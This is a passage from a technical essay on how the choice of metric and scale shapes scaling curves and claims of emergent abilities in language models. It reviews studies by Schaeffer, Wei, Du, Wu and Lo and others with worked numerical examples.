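The random numbers used in training can change the shape of a scaling curve. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) trained small models on counting and addition from hundreds of random seeds, which determine, for example, the starting values of the parameters. With the same data and settings, some seeds produced sharp curves and others nearly straight ones. On the counting task, average accuracy fell over some ranges of model size, although the average among successful runs never did. The dip would survive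 any monotone rescaling of the averages, but it came from a change in how many runs succeeded.

### Diminishing returns and power laws

Many people look at benchmark scores creeping from 90% towards 100% and conclude that larger models bring diminishing returns. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, reply that the same progress can look like exponential growth. They consider a task with many steps. If a model completes each step correctly with probability p, independently, and can't repair its mistakes, it completes H steps in a row with probability p^H. Setting this to one half gives the length of task that the model completes half the time:

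H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

They call H the horizon length. It increases with p, so under these assumptions it is a monotone rescaling of step accuracy. Here are five models whose horizon doubles each time:

| Model | Step accuracy | Gain in points | Horizon in steps | Gain in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | – | 1 | – |
| 2 | 70.7% | 20.7 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 84.1% | 13.4 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 91.7% | 7.6 | 8 | 4 |
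| 5 | 95.8% | 4.1 | 16 | 8 |

The gains shrink in one column and grow in the other. Taking the logarithm of the horizon would make the gains equal. If the scores only rank the models, none of these curves is the correct one, so the evidence supports neither diminishing nor accelerating returns in ability.

Sinha and colleagues prefer the horizon because employers often pay people for their time, so the length of task that a model can finish may track the model's economic value. This is an outside reason for choosing particular numbers, like the dollar salaries in Moffat's example. It could justify a claim about growing economic value if that value is proportional to task length.

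Their experiments also show that a measured horizon can be more than a relabelling of first-step accuracy. They gave models a dictionary that matched words to numbers, and in each turn asked them to look up a word and add its number to a running total. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, but the larger ones stayed accurate for many more turns. Models that were nearly tied on first-step accuracy therefore had a clear order by horizon. The formula failed because accuracy fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones.

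Board games are another case. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) point out in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that researchers often choose a metric because it ranks models accurately, without requiring the size of the scores to mean anything. One of their examples is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each player a strength, so that a player of strength x beats a player of strength y with probability x/(x + y). The Elo rating used in chess is the same strength on a logarithmic scale.

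Suppose four models, each with ten times the training compute of the last, have strengths of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. Their strength follows a power law in compute with an exponent of 1. Squaring the strengths makes the exponent 2, while Elo ratings rise in a straight line against the logarithm of compute and follow no power law at all. Against a fixed opponent of strength 10, the models win about 9%, 50%, 91% and 99% of their games, so by win rate progress seems to be running out. (An exponent is invariant on a ratio scale, because changing the unit only changes the constant in front of the power law.)

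Inflection points are just as movable. An inflection point is where a curve stops getting steeper and begins to flatten, and people may be tempted to treat it as the moment when an ability arrives. Fogelson and colleagues extend Schaeffer and colleagues' model to derive a formula for accuracy at training compute C on answers of T tokens:

accuracy = exp(−A × T × C^(−α))

where A and α are constants that describe how the loss falls with compute. Plotted against log C, this curve has its inflection point where accuracy is 1/e, or about 37%. If we square every accuracy, the inflection point moves to the model whose original accuracy was about 61%. That model has half the loss, which by their estimate takes roughly 90 times the training compute. Relabelling each accuracy as −ln(−ln(accuracy)) gives a straight line against log C, with no inflection point anywhere.

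### Straight lines and forecasts

A forecast usually starts with a formula that fits the smaller models. Lourie and colleagues examined a formula that makes task performance linear in a transformed measure of loss. The theorem about rising lists weakens the evidence from a good fit, because any single rising curve can be made perfectly straight by relabelling its scores. In the five-model example, a straight line against log compute explains all of the variation in the one-token scores and 57% of the variation in the twenty-token scores. When the scores are replaced by their logarithms, a straight line explains 99% of the variation for any answer length.

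The theorem only guarantees a separate relabelling for each curve, though. If one transformation, chosen in advance, straightens the curves for many tasks or families, the theorem doesn't explain that regularity. This is why the 39% found by Lourie and colleagues is informative. It is the share of cases in which a fairly simple rule worked with accuracy left as it is.

Extending the line depends on the scale even more directly. Suppose three models, each ten times larger than the last, score 10, 20 and 30. Extending the line gives a forecast of 40 for the next model. If we square the scores first, extend the last segment from 400 and 900 to 1,400, and take the square root, the forecast is about 37. Doing the same with logarithms gives 45. In fact, we can get any forecast x above 30 by choosing a relabelling that sends 10, 20, 30 and x to 1, 2, 3 and 4. The only prediction common to all relabellings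 is that the next model will beat the current best, and even this assumes that the trend won't reverse.

A forecast can be checked on any scale. If we square every score, "the next model will score 40" becomes "the next model will score 1,600", which is true in exactly the same cases. But the argument that the model will score 40 *because* the trend is a straight line depends on the scale. Researchers who forecast from a fitted formula therefore need another reason to trust its scale, and the best one is a record of correct predictions for models that they left out of the fit. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) tests its own formula and rival ones this way, by extrapolating them to the performance of language models on various tasks. Such a record supports the formula on the tasks where it has worked, but Lourie and colleagues warn that a curve can have a structural break, where the function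 that describes the small models no longer applies to the large ones.

### Jumps

The strictest form of abruptness would be a discontinuity, where the score skips from one value to a higher one. Suppose there were a model at every possible training scale. As training compute approaches 10²³ FLOPs, the score climbs towards 30 without reaching it, and at 10²³ FLOPs it is 70. A continuous rescaling g changes these two values to g(30) and g(70). Since g(70) is larger than g(30), the jump remains, though g can make its size any positive number. A continuous rescaling also can't create a jump in an unbroken curve, so the claim that there is a jump at 10²³ FLOPs survives every continuous rescaling.

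A discontinuous relabelling can put a jump in a smooth curve. For example, adding 100 to every score above 50 preserves the order of the models but breaks the curve where it crosses 50. Whether this relabelling is admissible depends on how we define an ordinal scale. Marichal allows only strictly increasing bijections, which pair every old number with one new number and leave no new number unused. Such a function can't skip a range of numbers, so it has to be continuous. A looser definition allows any strictly increasing function, including discontinuous ones.

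A relabelling that only has to cover the scores models actually get can even remove a jump. In the example, subtracting 40 from every score of 70 or more closes the gap without tying any models, because no model below 10²³ FLOPs scored exactly 30. If the smaller models had all scored 30, the same subtraction would tie them with the model at 70, and no strictly increasing relabelling could close the gap. A result named after the economist Gérard Debreu covers the general case. *Debreu's open gap lemma for semiorders* (2020) proves a weak version of it by building a strictly increasing function that removes every gap with exactly one end point among the scores.

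Real families contain only a handful of models, and we can always draw a continuous curve through a finite number of points. If scores go from 2% to 80% between neighbouring models, the curve could have either a jump or a smooth rise between their sizes. Training more models in between would narrow the range of sizes in which the rise happens, but never to a single point.

One response is to define emergence as a property of a limit. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, calls an ability a candidate for emergence if every finite curve in a sequence is smooth but the curves approach one that changes sharply. Zhao also shows that a pass mark alone can produce a jump. If the underlying score grows continuously with the logarithm of scale, a benchmark that reports 1 above the pass mark and 0 below it will still jump. A pass mark is not a monotone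 rescaling, so the jump in the reported score doesn't imply one in the underlying score.

### Plotting against compute or its logarithm

The horizontal axis also affects how abrupt a curve looks. Researchers can't relabel training scale arbitrarily, but they can choose to plot it on a linear or logarithmic axis. Suppose five models trained with 10²⁰, 10²¹, 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOPs score 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. The curve is a straight line on a logarithmic axis, but on a linear axis the first four models fall in the leftmost tenth of the plot, so the curve rises steeply and then flattens. If the scores were proportional to compute instead, the curve would be straight on a linear axis, while on a logarithmic axis it would have a long flat stretch and a steep rise at the end.

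The accuracy formula from Fogelson and colleagues behaves like this second case. They describe its curve as very gradual when plotted against compute and more abrupt against the logarithm of compute. Schaeffer and colleagues also plot their sharp-looking curves on a logarithmic axis for model size.

Both plots are accurate, so anyone who claims that a rise happens within a "short stretch" of training scale should specify whether short means a small ratio or a small difference. "Within a tenfold increase in compute" is clear in any unit, but it doesn't justify a claim of sharpness for an ordinal score, because the share of the rise that falls within that stretch still depends on how the vertical axis is scaled. Turning points, plateaus and other features that depend only on order are the same with either horizontal axis, since taking logarithms keeps the models in the same order from left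 to right.

The emergence score is unaffected by this choice because its formula uses the order of the models along the horizontal axis but not the distances between them. The twenty-token curve would still have a score of 16 if the fifth model were a thousand times larger than the fourth instead of ten times. A family with few large models can therefore seem sharper because its last step spans a wider range of sizes, and Schaeffer and colleagues include sparse sampling of large models among the causes of apparent emergence.

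## Re-examining the evidence that emergence is an artefact of the metric

Schaeffer and colleagues made the best-known case that sharp scaling curves come from the researcher's choice of metric, though they didn't mention scale types. The BIG-bench paper had already reported that accuracy on a task can jump while cross-entropy loss doesn't, and had suggested that the metric was partly responsible. Schaeffer and colleagues turned this suggestion into predictions and tested them on language models, published results and image models.

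The experiments change the score in several ways, only some of which are monotone rescalings. We know from the invariance argument, before collecting any data, that a monotone rescaling can make sharpness appear or disappear. The other changes add new information about the models, so we have to look at the result of each one.

### Two arithmetic tasks

The argument starts from the p^L formula. Suppose a model's cross-entropy loss per token falls as a power law in its parameter count N:

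loss(N) = (N/c)^α

where c is a positive constant and α is negative. The probability of getting one token right is exp(−loss), so the probability of getting all L tokens right is exp(−L × loss). The expected number of wrong tokens is about L × (1 − exp(−loss)), which approximates the token edit distance (edit distance counted in tokens instead of characters). On a logarithmic size axis, accuracy on long answers stays near zero and then shoots up, while edit distance improves steadily. As in the earlier case of independent digits, a single number determines both scores, so accuracy is a monotone rescaling of edit distance with its sign reversed.

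Schaeffer and colleagues call edit distance a linear metric, but it is linear only in the error rate per token, not in the loss, where their derivation begins. Doubling the loss from 1 to 2 raises the error rate from 63% to 86%, an increase of only about a third. Someone who took the loss as the natural scale would say that edit distance distorts it too.

For the real test, they used the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI offered through its programming interface in March 2023, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models saw two worked examples and then had to multiply two two-digit numbers or add two four-digit numbers. Schaeffer and colleagues predicted that:

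- scoring the same outputs by edit distance would turn a sharp curve into a smooth one
- a larger test set would show that the small models have some accuracy after all
- longer answers would lower accuracy roughly geometrically, and raise edit distance roughly in proportion to length

The results matched all three predictions. When the answer had four or five digits, accuracy showed the familiar jump but edit distance did not. With more test questions, every model scored above chance even when measured by accuracy.

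Both plots describe the same outputs, so the models' behaviour can't explain why one is sharp and the other smooth. But real errors needn't follow the formula, and exact match and edit distance can rank two models in opposite orders, as in the earlier example with four-digit answers. Edit distance depends on how many digits of a wrong answer are right, which exact match ignores, so on real outputs the two metrics measure different attributes.

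Once the larger test set had separated the small models, both curves rose across all four models, so some strictly increasing function turns one curve into the other. This is weak evidence that the two metrics measure the same thing, because such a function exists for any two rising curves over the same models. The roughly geometric fall in accuracy with answer length is better evidence, because the formula predicts it and there is no reason to expect it from two metrics that merely rise together.

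The extra test questions broke the tie among the small models, which had all scored zero. No monotone rescaling can do this, because rescaling preserves order, including ties. The tie broke because a larger test can register a success rate that a smaller one rounds to zero. Wei and colleagues had described emergent abilities as staying near chance until some threshold, and for these two tasks the extra data undermined that description more than the change of metric did.

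### Counting metrics on BIG-bench

Outsiders couldn't query most of the other model families claimed to have emergent abilities, so Schaeffer and colleagues used published BIG-bench results. They reasoned that a real emergent ability should look emergent under all reasonable metrics, whereas emergence caused by the metric should appear mainly under a few.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* reports that at most 5 of BIG-bench's 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence, as measured by the emergence score. In a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had annotated by hand, only 4 of the 39 metrics appeared, and two of them, exact string match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the cases. Multiple-choice grade gives a model 1 if it puts the highest probability on the correct option and 0 otherwise.

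The premise is too strong if "all reasonable metrics" includes every monotone rescaling, because no rising curve can be sharp under all of them, however the models learned the task. A fair test has to compare metrics that people chose for independent reasons, which is closer to what the BIG-bench data offer.

Even then, the 92% is hard to interpret without a base rate. The same two metrics would be only slightly over-represented among the emergent curves if they supplied 80% of all BIG-bench curves, but heavily over-represented if they supplied 20%. Counting metrics has a similar problem. Some of the 39 have names, such as "gender_minority_bias_score" and "targets_reached", that suggest they apply to only a few tasks and so had few chances to show emergence.

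Schaeffer and colleagues also raise the possibility that some curves look sharp by chance, which is likely with at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families. (They put the number of combinations at around a million, but these figures multiply to 88,000.) This concern is about noise and would remain even if everybody agreed on the right scale.

### Rescoring LaMDA

BIG-bench includes the outputs of Google's LaMDA family. Schaeffer and colleagues used these outputs to rescore the tasks on which LaMDA's abilities looked emergent under multiple-choice grade. The emergent abilities disappeared under the Brier score, which penalizes the squared difference between a model's probabilities and the truth.

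This change of metric isn't a relabelling either. Take two questions with two options each, and for each question let the penalty be (1 − p)², where p is the probability on the correct option:

| | p on question 1 | p on question 2 | Multiple-choice grade | Mean penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.51 | 0.51 | 100% | 0.24 |
| Model B | 0.99 | 0.49 | 50% | 0.13 |

Model A has the better grade because the option it rates most probable is right more often, while model B has the better (lower) Brier score because its probabilities are more accurate.

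*Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, still presents the suddenness of emergence as contested. It says that metrics such as accuracy jump sharply because they are non-smooth. This is true of a single question, where a tiny change in probability can turn a 0 into a 1. But the average over a thousand questions can still rise gradually, with a few more questions switching to 1 at each model size. The average jumps only if many questions switch at about the same model size. A threshold on each question doesn't guarantee that, so something about the models or the choice of questions must cause it.

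### Making image models look emergent

As far as Schaeffer and colleagues knew, nobody had seen abrupt transitions in image models, so they set out to produce some.

They first trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then rebuild it, on CIFAR100, a collection of small photographs. The mean squared error of the rebuilt images fell smoothly as the networks grew. They then counted the share of images with an error below a cut-off, and for some cut-offs this share rose sharply. With a cut-off of 0.004, errors of 0.005 and 0.05 both count as failures, so they affect the new score equally.

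In a second experiment, a family of small networks learned to read handwritten digits. Accuracy on single digits followed a smooth S-shaped curve. The researchers then gave credit only when a network read K separate digits correctly, which produced a sharper curve. If the K digits are independent draws, the new score is p^K, the same formula as p^L with digits in place of tokens, so here the sharp curve is a monotone rescaling of the smooth one. For K = 10, single-digit accuracies of 50%, 80% and 95% become 0.1%, 11% and 60%.

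The third experiment used transformers to classify sequences of up to five handwritten characters. An ability again seemed to emerge when a sequence counted as correct only if every character was classified correctly. This score is close to a rescaling of per-character accuracy, but a network's errors within a sequence may depend on each other.

All three experiments show that a researcher can produce a sharp curve by choosing a metric, but they don't show how the sharp curves in the language-model literature arose.

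| Step | What changes | Does the invariance argument cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical model: one token to L tokens | Monotone rescaling | Yes |
| GPT-3: accuracy to edit distance | Different attribute | No |
| GPT-3: more test questions | Finer resolution | No |
| LaMDA: multiple-choice grade to Brier score | Different attribute | No |
| Autoencoders: squared error to share below a cut-off | Many-to-one threshold on each image | No |
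| Digits: one correct to K correct | Monotone rescaling | Yes |
| Characters: one correct to a whole sequence correct | Roughly a monotone rescaling | Only if errors are independent |

### Smoothness is a shape too

Schaeffer and colleagues write in their abstract that linear or continuous metrics "produce smooth, continuous, predictable changes in model performance". Their results fit this description of the metrics, but as a claim about the underlying ability it has the same weakness as the claim they criticize. We can relabel a steady rise in the number of correct digits so that it looks as sudden as anything in the emergence literature.

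It is easier to show that an ability's sharpness depends on the metric than to show that the ability grew smoothly. A single counterexample refutes the claim that an ability is sharp under every metric, and Schaeffer and colleagues supplied several. Showing smooth growth requires a scale on which equal differences in score represent equal amounts of ability, and edit distance isn't such a scale. Schaeffer and colleagues mostly claim only that the sharpness depends on the metric. They say explicitly that language models may still have emergent abilities, and that the ones already claimed are probably a mirage. But "mirage" suggests that a true, smooth curve lies behind the false one, and the experiments can't establish that.

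A rival account, attributed to Caballero and colleagues, also depends on the choice of vertical scale. It says that performance follows one power law up to some size and a different one afterwards, so emergence is a real change in the governing law. But the exponent of a power law depends on the vertical scale, and for a rising curve so does the bend between two power laws. We would need a reason to trust the scale before treating the bend as a real change in the model.

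### Wei's replies

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Jason Wei defends exact match as what users care about and answers several other objections. His best reply is that finding a smooth "surrogate" metric would be very significant if researchers could use it to forecast the sharp one. They would have to extrapolate the surrogate to a large model and then translate it into accuracy, and when he wrote the post, he had seen no substantial evidence that anyone could do this.

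He bases this partly on the appendix to the 2022 paper, in which Wei and colleagues examined six BIG-bench tasks that they considered emergent for LaMDA. On these tasks, cross-entropy loss improved even among models that still scored close to random, which had up to about 27 billion parameters. The loss therefore ranked models that were roughly tied on accuracy, but its curve did not straightforwardly show where accuracy would rise sharply.

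This shifts the dispute from the shape of the scaling curve to the accuracy of past forecasts, which is an improvement because we can check a forecast on any scale.

Wei's post also gives cases where a finer metric didn't smooth the curve. On a task of transcribing words into the phonetic alphabet, cross-entropy loss has a large, hard-to-predict kink. On another task, several BIG-bench metrics that give partial credit rise sharply at the same model size as the strict one. Monotone rescaling can remove a kink in a rising curve just as it can remove a jump, so neither case proves that the ability appeared suddenly. The agreement between metrics is more interesting, because the theorem about rising lists doesn't explain why scores that reward different things should all rise sharply at the same size.

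Others had objected that accuracy would rise continuously if there were enough intermediate models. Wei grants that this is reasonable in theory, but says performance would still be flat below some size and start rising above it. His claim is now about where improvement begins rather than how fast it happens, and it is ordinal if "flat" means tied. It can also be tested the way Schaeffer and colleagues tested GPT-3, when they used more questions and found that the small models weren't tied.

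Wei finishes with two examples that he considers especially convincing. In some model families, performance falls over several model sizes before it spikes. Wei doubts that changing the metric would make this look smooth. He is right about the fall, which a monotone rescaling cannot remove, but such a rescaling can flatten the spike. His other example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. This works worse than answering directly for small models and much better for large ones. A monotone rescaling preserves the change from worse to better but can alter the size of the improvement.

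Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking*, a blog post on the same dispute, compares a language model to someone learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. With practice the athlete's jump height grows steadily, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises quickly from almost nothing to near certainty. The analogy breaks down because we can measure jump height in centimetres, on a ratio scale that doesn't depend on hurdles, and so can say that the athlete improved steadily. Researchers have no such scale for skill at arithmetic or chemistry, only success or failure on particular tasks.

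The post nevertheless concludes that not all emergence is a mirage. Many real tasks, especially those that involve reasoning, require a model to get every step in a series right, so success really is all-or-nothing. We may not know how to break a task into steps until someone has solved it. In that case, nobody can calculate the smooth metric in advance, and even a perfect forecast of a model's loss might not let us predict which new tasks it will solve.

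### A plateau that survived two other metrics

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) challenge the metric explanation most directly, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens, tested saved copies of each about every 43 billion tokens, and plotted the scores on twelve benchmarks against pre-training loss.

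Scores improved from the start on eight benchmarks. On the other four, all three models scored at the level of random guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then their scores began to rise. The four were MMLU and its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, which both consist of multiple-choice exam questions, and the mathematics set GSM8K in English and Chinese.

Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, to check whether the original metric was responsible for the apparent emergence. Both scores improved once the loss fell below 2.2, but the Brier score was already improving at higher losses. Du and colleagues argue that the Brier score can improve without any progress on the task, because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options.

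We can check this with four options. If a model gives a probability of 0.25 to the correct option and 0.75 to one wrong option, its Brier score is 0.75² + 0.75² = 1.125. If it spreads its probability evenly, the score is 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. The second score is considerably better, although the correct option has a probability of 0.25 in both cases.

Du and colleagues report a performance plateau that ends once the loss is low enough, after which performance climbs gradually rather than abruptly. Monotone rescaling preserves the plateau and its end point if the scores on the plateau are really tied. This plateau is more convincing than one in accuracy alone, because the probability of the correct option has no threshold that could hide small gains.

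Their correlations give a more mixed picture. They report both Spearman's correlation, which uses only ranks, and Pearson's, which measures how close the points come to a straight line. (All the values are negative, because lower loss goes with higher scores, so the table leaves out the minus signs.)

| Benchmark | Group | Spearman | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Improves from the start | 0.996 | 0.994 |
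| RACE | Improves from the start | 0.977 | 0.963 |
| GSM8K | Flat, then rising | 0.975 | 0.874 |
| MMLU | Flat, then rising | 0.804 | 0.903 |
| C-Eval | Flat, then rising | 0.831 | 0.884 |

MMLU and C-Eval have clearly weaker rank correlations with the loss, as we would expect if the scores on a long plateau are in random order. But GSM8K's rank correlation is as strong as that of RACE, a reading test from the smooth group, and only Pearson's correlation, which depends on the vertical scale, distinguishes the two. Either few of the checkpoints were on the GSM8K plateau, or their scores were already rising slowly. The evidence for an ordinal plateau is therefore stronger for MMLU and C-Eval than for GSM8K.

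### Easy and hard questions that cancel out

An average score can also stay flat while scores rise on some questions and fall on others. Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models on MMLU's 14,042 questions, which they sorted into ten groups by difficulty. They scored each answer by −(1 − p)², where p is the model's probability for the correct option divided by its total probability for all the available options.

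On the hardest questions, performance got worse with scale and then improved. On the easiest, it improved, got worse and then improved again. Below a training compute of roughly 3 × 10²² FLOPs, the two patterns approximately cancelled out, so the overall curve was flat. Overall performance rose sharply when the easy questions began to improve again. Wu and Lo found similar patterns on six tasks with emergent abilities.

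Wu and Lo suggest that hard questions contain a distraction that models learn to fall for before they learn to avoid it. One MMLU question asks where heat *doesn't* flow according to the second law of thermodynamics. On average, smaller models gave the correct option the lowest probability, and one of the two options they rated most likely would be correct without the "doesn't". For the easy questions, Wu and Lo point to double descent, a known pattern in which a network's errors fall, rise and fall again as it grows.

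Monotone rescaling preserves troughs and peaks, unlike the sharpness of a rise, but some of the troughs disappeared when Wu and Lo changed the metric. When they used the raw probability of the correct option instead of its share, performance on arithmetic and on a set of questions in Persian never got worse with scale in any group. When they used accuracy, the easy questions kept their early peak, but performance on the hard ones mostly fell and then stayed low. The metrics must therefore rank some of the models differently. The raw probability is close to zero both for a model with no preference among the options and for one that prefers a wrong option, so it can't distinguish them. Invariance can't settle which metric to use, because that depends on what we want to measure.

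Wu and Lo's result may also be a statistical artefact, because they defined difficulty by the average score of the models below the take-off point, the same models whose early curves they wanted to explain. Suppose the smallest models spread their probability evenly across the options, somewhat larger ones arbitrarily put more on particular options, and still larger ones do so less strongly. A question would then count as easy if the middle group happened to put more probability on the right option. The curve for easy questions would rise and then fall, and the curve for hard questions would do the opposite, even without distraction or double descent.

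One of Wu and Lo's examples fits this explanation well. Asked what people make from cacao seeds, three models of the Pythia family gave chocolate a probability of 37%, 71% and 32%, in order of size. However, Wu and Lo applied the same procedure to three tasks without emergence and didn't find the pattern, which they should have if sorting alone produced it. But models leave chance level earlier on those tasks, so luck has less effect. Sorting the questions with one set of models and plotting the curves of another would be a cleaner test.

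The continuous score didn't smooth every curve either. The curve for the Persian questions was smooth, but the curves for MMLU and arithmetic still rose steeply after the take-off point. Like Wei's kink in cross-entropy, this refutes the idea that continuous metrics always give smooth curves, but it doesn't show that the ability itself jumped.

Wu and Lo also tried to forecast the rise by fitting separate curves to the easy and hard questions, using only models below the take-off point. They averaged the two forecasts and converted the result to accuracy. On MMLU this method predicted the rise, while a standard S-shaped fit to overall accuracy did not. This partly answers Wei's challenge, but they had located the take-off point by eye on curves that included the larger models, so the forecast relied partly on the results it was meant to predict.

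### From log-likelihood to accuracy

All three authors of the mirage paper later helped to trace where multiple-choice scores stop following training compute. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, used five model families and twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how strongly a family's scores correlated with training compute. They repeated this at every stage of the calculation that leads from a model's raw output to its accuracy:

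1. Start with the log-likelihood of the correct option.
2. Exponentiate it to get a probability.
3. Divide by the total probability of all the available options.
4. Give the model 1 if the correct option has the highest probability, and 0 otherwise.

The main illustration is ARC Challenge, a set of science questions. At the first stage, scores on about 90% of the questions had a correlation with compute above 0.75. Exponentiating is a monotone rescaling, so it left the rank correlations unchanged. Dividing by the total reduced that share to 40%, and marking each answer right or wrong reduced it further.

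The wrong options cause the damage at the third stage, because whether a model answers correctly depends on their probabilities as well as the correct option's. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 0.4 answers correctly if three wrong options get 0.2 each, but incorrectly if a single wrong option gets 0.6. As models grow, they tend to give more probability to both the correct option and the listed wrong ones, but the amount on the wrong ones can vary by several orders of magnitude.

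These results separate exponentiating from dividing by the total, which the earlier paper had treated together. Exponentiating is nonlinear and can change the shape of a curve as much as we like, but it keeps the models in the same order. Dividing by the total brings in new information and changes that order. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues also found that replacing accuracy with the Brier score, which the 2023 paper had used to smooth LaMDA's curves, couldn't undo the reordering. A metric can therefore give a smoother curve without restoring the models' order by log-likelihood.

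Part of the drop at the last stage may have nothing to do with disorder. A right-or-wrong score creates many ties, and ties limit Spearman's correlation even when every model above a certain size answers correctly and every smaller one fails. With many models, if a share q of them answer correctly, the highest possible value is

√(3q(1 − q))

The highest possible correlation between a model's size rank and whether it answers a question correctly is 0.87 when half the models succeed, but only 0.52 when just the largest tenth do. A correlation above 0.75 is possible only if between a quarter and three quarters of the models get the question right. A question that only the largest models can answer would therefore count as unpredictable by this measure, even if every model that got it right was larger than every model that got it wrong.

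Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, used a more thoroughly ordinal method to predict which of several models would do best on a hard benchmark without running it. They ran each model on solutions written by stronger models and recorded statistics such as how often the next token of the solution was among the model's top predictions. They then fitted a combination of 80 such statistics to pairwise comparisons, using only which model in each pair did better on other benchmarks.

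For 18 models and six benchmarks, the resulting order had an average Spearman correlation of 0.81 with the true order on benchmarks left out of the fit. For cross-entropy loss on ordinary web text, the correlation was only 0.36. Because both the fit and the check use only the order of the scores, squaring every benchmark score would leave the 0.81 unchanged. The result is also an encouraging reply to Wei's complaint about surrogates, though ranking existing models is easier than predicting when a larger one will succeed. Patel and colleagues point out that when all the small models have indistinguishable accuracies, there is "no ordinal signal to fit", so they look for one in the token probabilities.

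The 0.36 seems to contradict Du and colleagues, who found rank correlations above 0.9 between loss and most benchmarks. Training data probably explains the difference. Du and colleagues trained all their models on the same text, while Patel and colleagues compared models from six families. *Small-Scale Experiments* reports that loss corresponds to capability as long as the training data stays fixed, even if the architecture or tokenizer changes.

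### Which irregular curves the metric could explain

The metric explanation was meant to account for abrupt rises. Among the 28 tasks that Lourie and colleagues found unpredictable, it best fits the "breakthrough" ones, where performance follows an S-shaped curve that is hard to extrapolate from its flat beginning.

Monotone rescaling preserves the order of scores, so it cannot remove inverse, nonmonotonic or trendless patterns from a scaling curve. If a new metric removes them, it uses different information from the original score, as when the dips in Wu and Lo's curves disappeared under the raw probability.

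Even these ordinal types can change from one study to the next, as the type did for CommonsenseQA. Lourie and colleagues found different trends on three of the ten tasks shared by the two studies in that comparison. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, appeared to have no trend in one study because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. A trend emerged in the other study, which covered a wider range.

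Changing the horizontal axis can also change how models rank. Lourie and colleagues plotted benchmark scores against loss for models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the two sets of models followed the same curve when the loss was measured on held-out C4 text. When the loss was measured on computer code, the models trained on C4 seemed much better at equal loss. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, the same switch reversed which collection looked better. The benchmark scores were the same in both plots. Parameter count and training compute don't have this problem, because they don't depend on a choice of test text.

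## Comparing two model families: order, crossings and gaps

Researchers often plot two model families on the same graph to decide which design or training dataset to use. They may conclude that family A is ahead of family B, that B overtakes A at some size, or that B is catching up. The first two claims are about order, but the third compares distances. Suppose each family has a small model and a large one that is ten times bigger:

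| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Family A | 50 | 70 |
| Family B | 20 | 50 |
| Vertical gap | 30 | 20 |

The vertical gap is the difference between the two families' scores at the same training scale. It narrows from 30 (50 − 20) to 20 (70 − 50), so B seems to be catching up. If we relabel 70 as 100 and keep 20 and 50 unchanged, the order of the scores stays the same, but the gap now widens from 30 to 50. If we relabel 70 as 80 instead, the gap stays at 30.

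If both families improve with size and A leads at both sizes, a monotone rescaling can make their curves converge, diverge or run parallel. A's large model has the highest of the four scores and B's small model has the lowest. Raising the highest score can make the gap between the large models as wide as we like, and lowering the lowest score can do the same for the gap between the small models.

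### Order and crossings

A monotone rescaling shared by both families never changes which of two models scores higher, so the same family leads at each training scale before and after rescaling. A crossing is a training scale at which the leading family changes, so rescaling can't create, remove or move one, or change which family overtakes the other. With more than two families, the order of crossings is also preserved, so if B overtakes C and later A, it does so in that order after any shared monotone rescaling.

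The location of a crossing is harder to establish from real data, because most families contain only a few models. Suppose A scores 40 with 1 billion parameters and 50 with 10 billion, while B scores 30 and 70. Joining the points with straight lines on a logarithmic size axis puts the crossing at about 2.2 billion parameters. If we square the scores and draw new straight lines, the crossing moves to about 1.7 billion. The lines are guesses about the scores of models that nobody trained. We know only that B overtakes A somewhere between 1 and 10 billion parameters, which remains true under every order-preserving rescaling of the scores.

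### Horizontal gaps

The horizontal gap is the ratio of the training scales at which two families reach the same score. In the first example, B's large model ties with A's small one, so B needs ten times the training scale to reach that score. A rescaling keeps the two models tied and doesn't change the horizontal axis, so the factor of ten survives.

Someone who believes that B is catching up can often show it by comparing how much larger B must be to match A at different levels of performance. Suppose B needs 10 billion parameters to match A's 1-billion model, but only 30 billion to match A's 10-billion model. B's disadvantage has fallen from tenfold to threefold, and this remains true under any monotone rescaling of the score. It helps to name each level by a model ("as good as A's 1-billion model") rather than by a score such as 50, which is only a label.

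Unlike crossings, horizontal gaps compare models of different sizes, so they require the same rescaling at every size. If someone rescaled the small models' scores one way and the large models' scores another, A would still lead at the same sizes as before, but B's large model might no longer tie with A's small one.

### Interactions that a relabelling can remove

In statistics, two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other. Here the factors are model family and size, so a vertical gap that changes with size is an interaction. Loftus, who rejected most claims about interactions in memory research, also worked out which ones survive monotone rescaling.

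Loftus imagined a memory experiment in which people have to remember something for 5 or 20 seconds under two conditions. Success rates fall with time in both conditions, but by more in the second. Whether people forget faster in the second condition depends on how the quality of the stored information relates to the success rate. He drew four increasing functions that might connect them. Forgetting is faster in the second condition on two of them, equally fast in both on the third, and slower in the second on the fourth.

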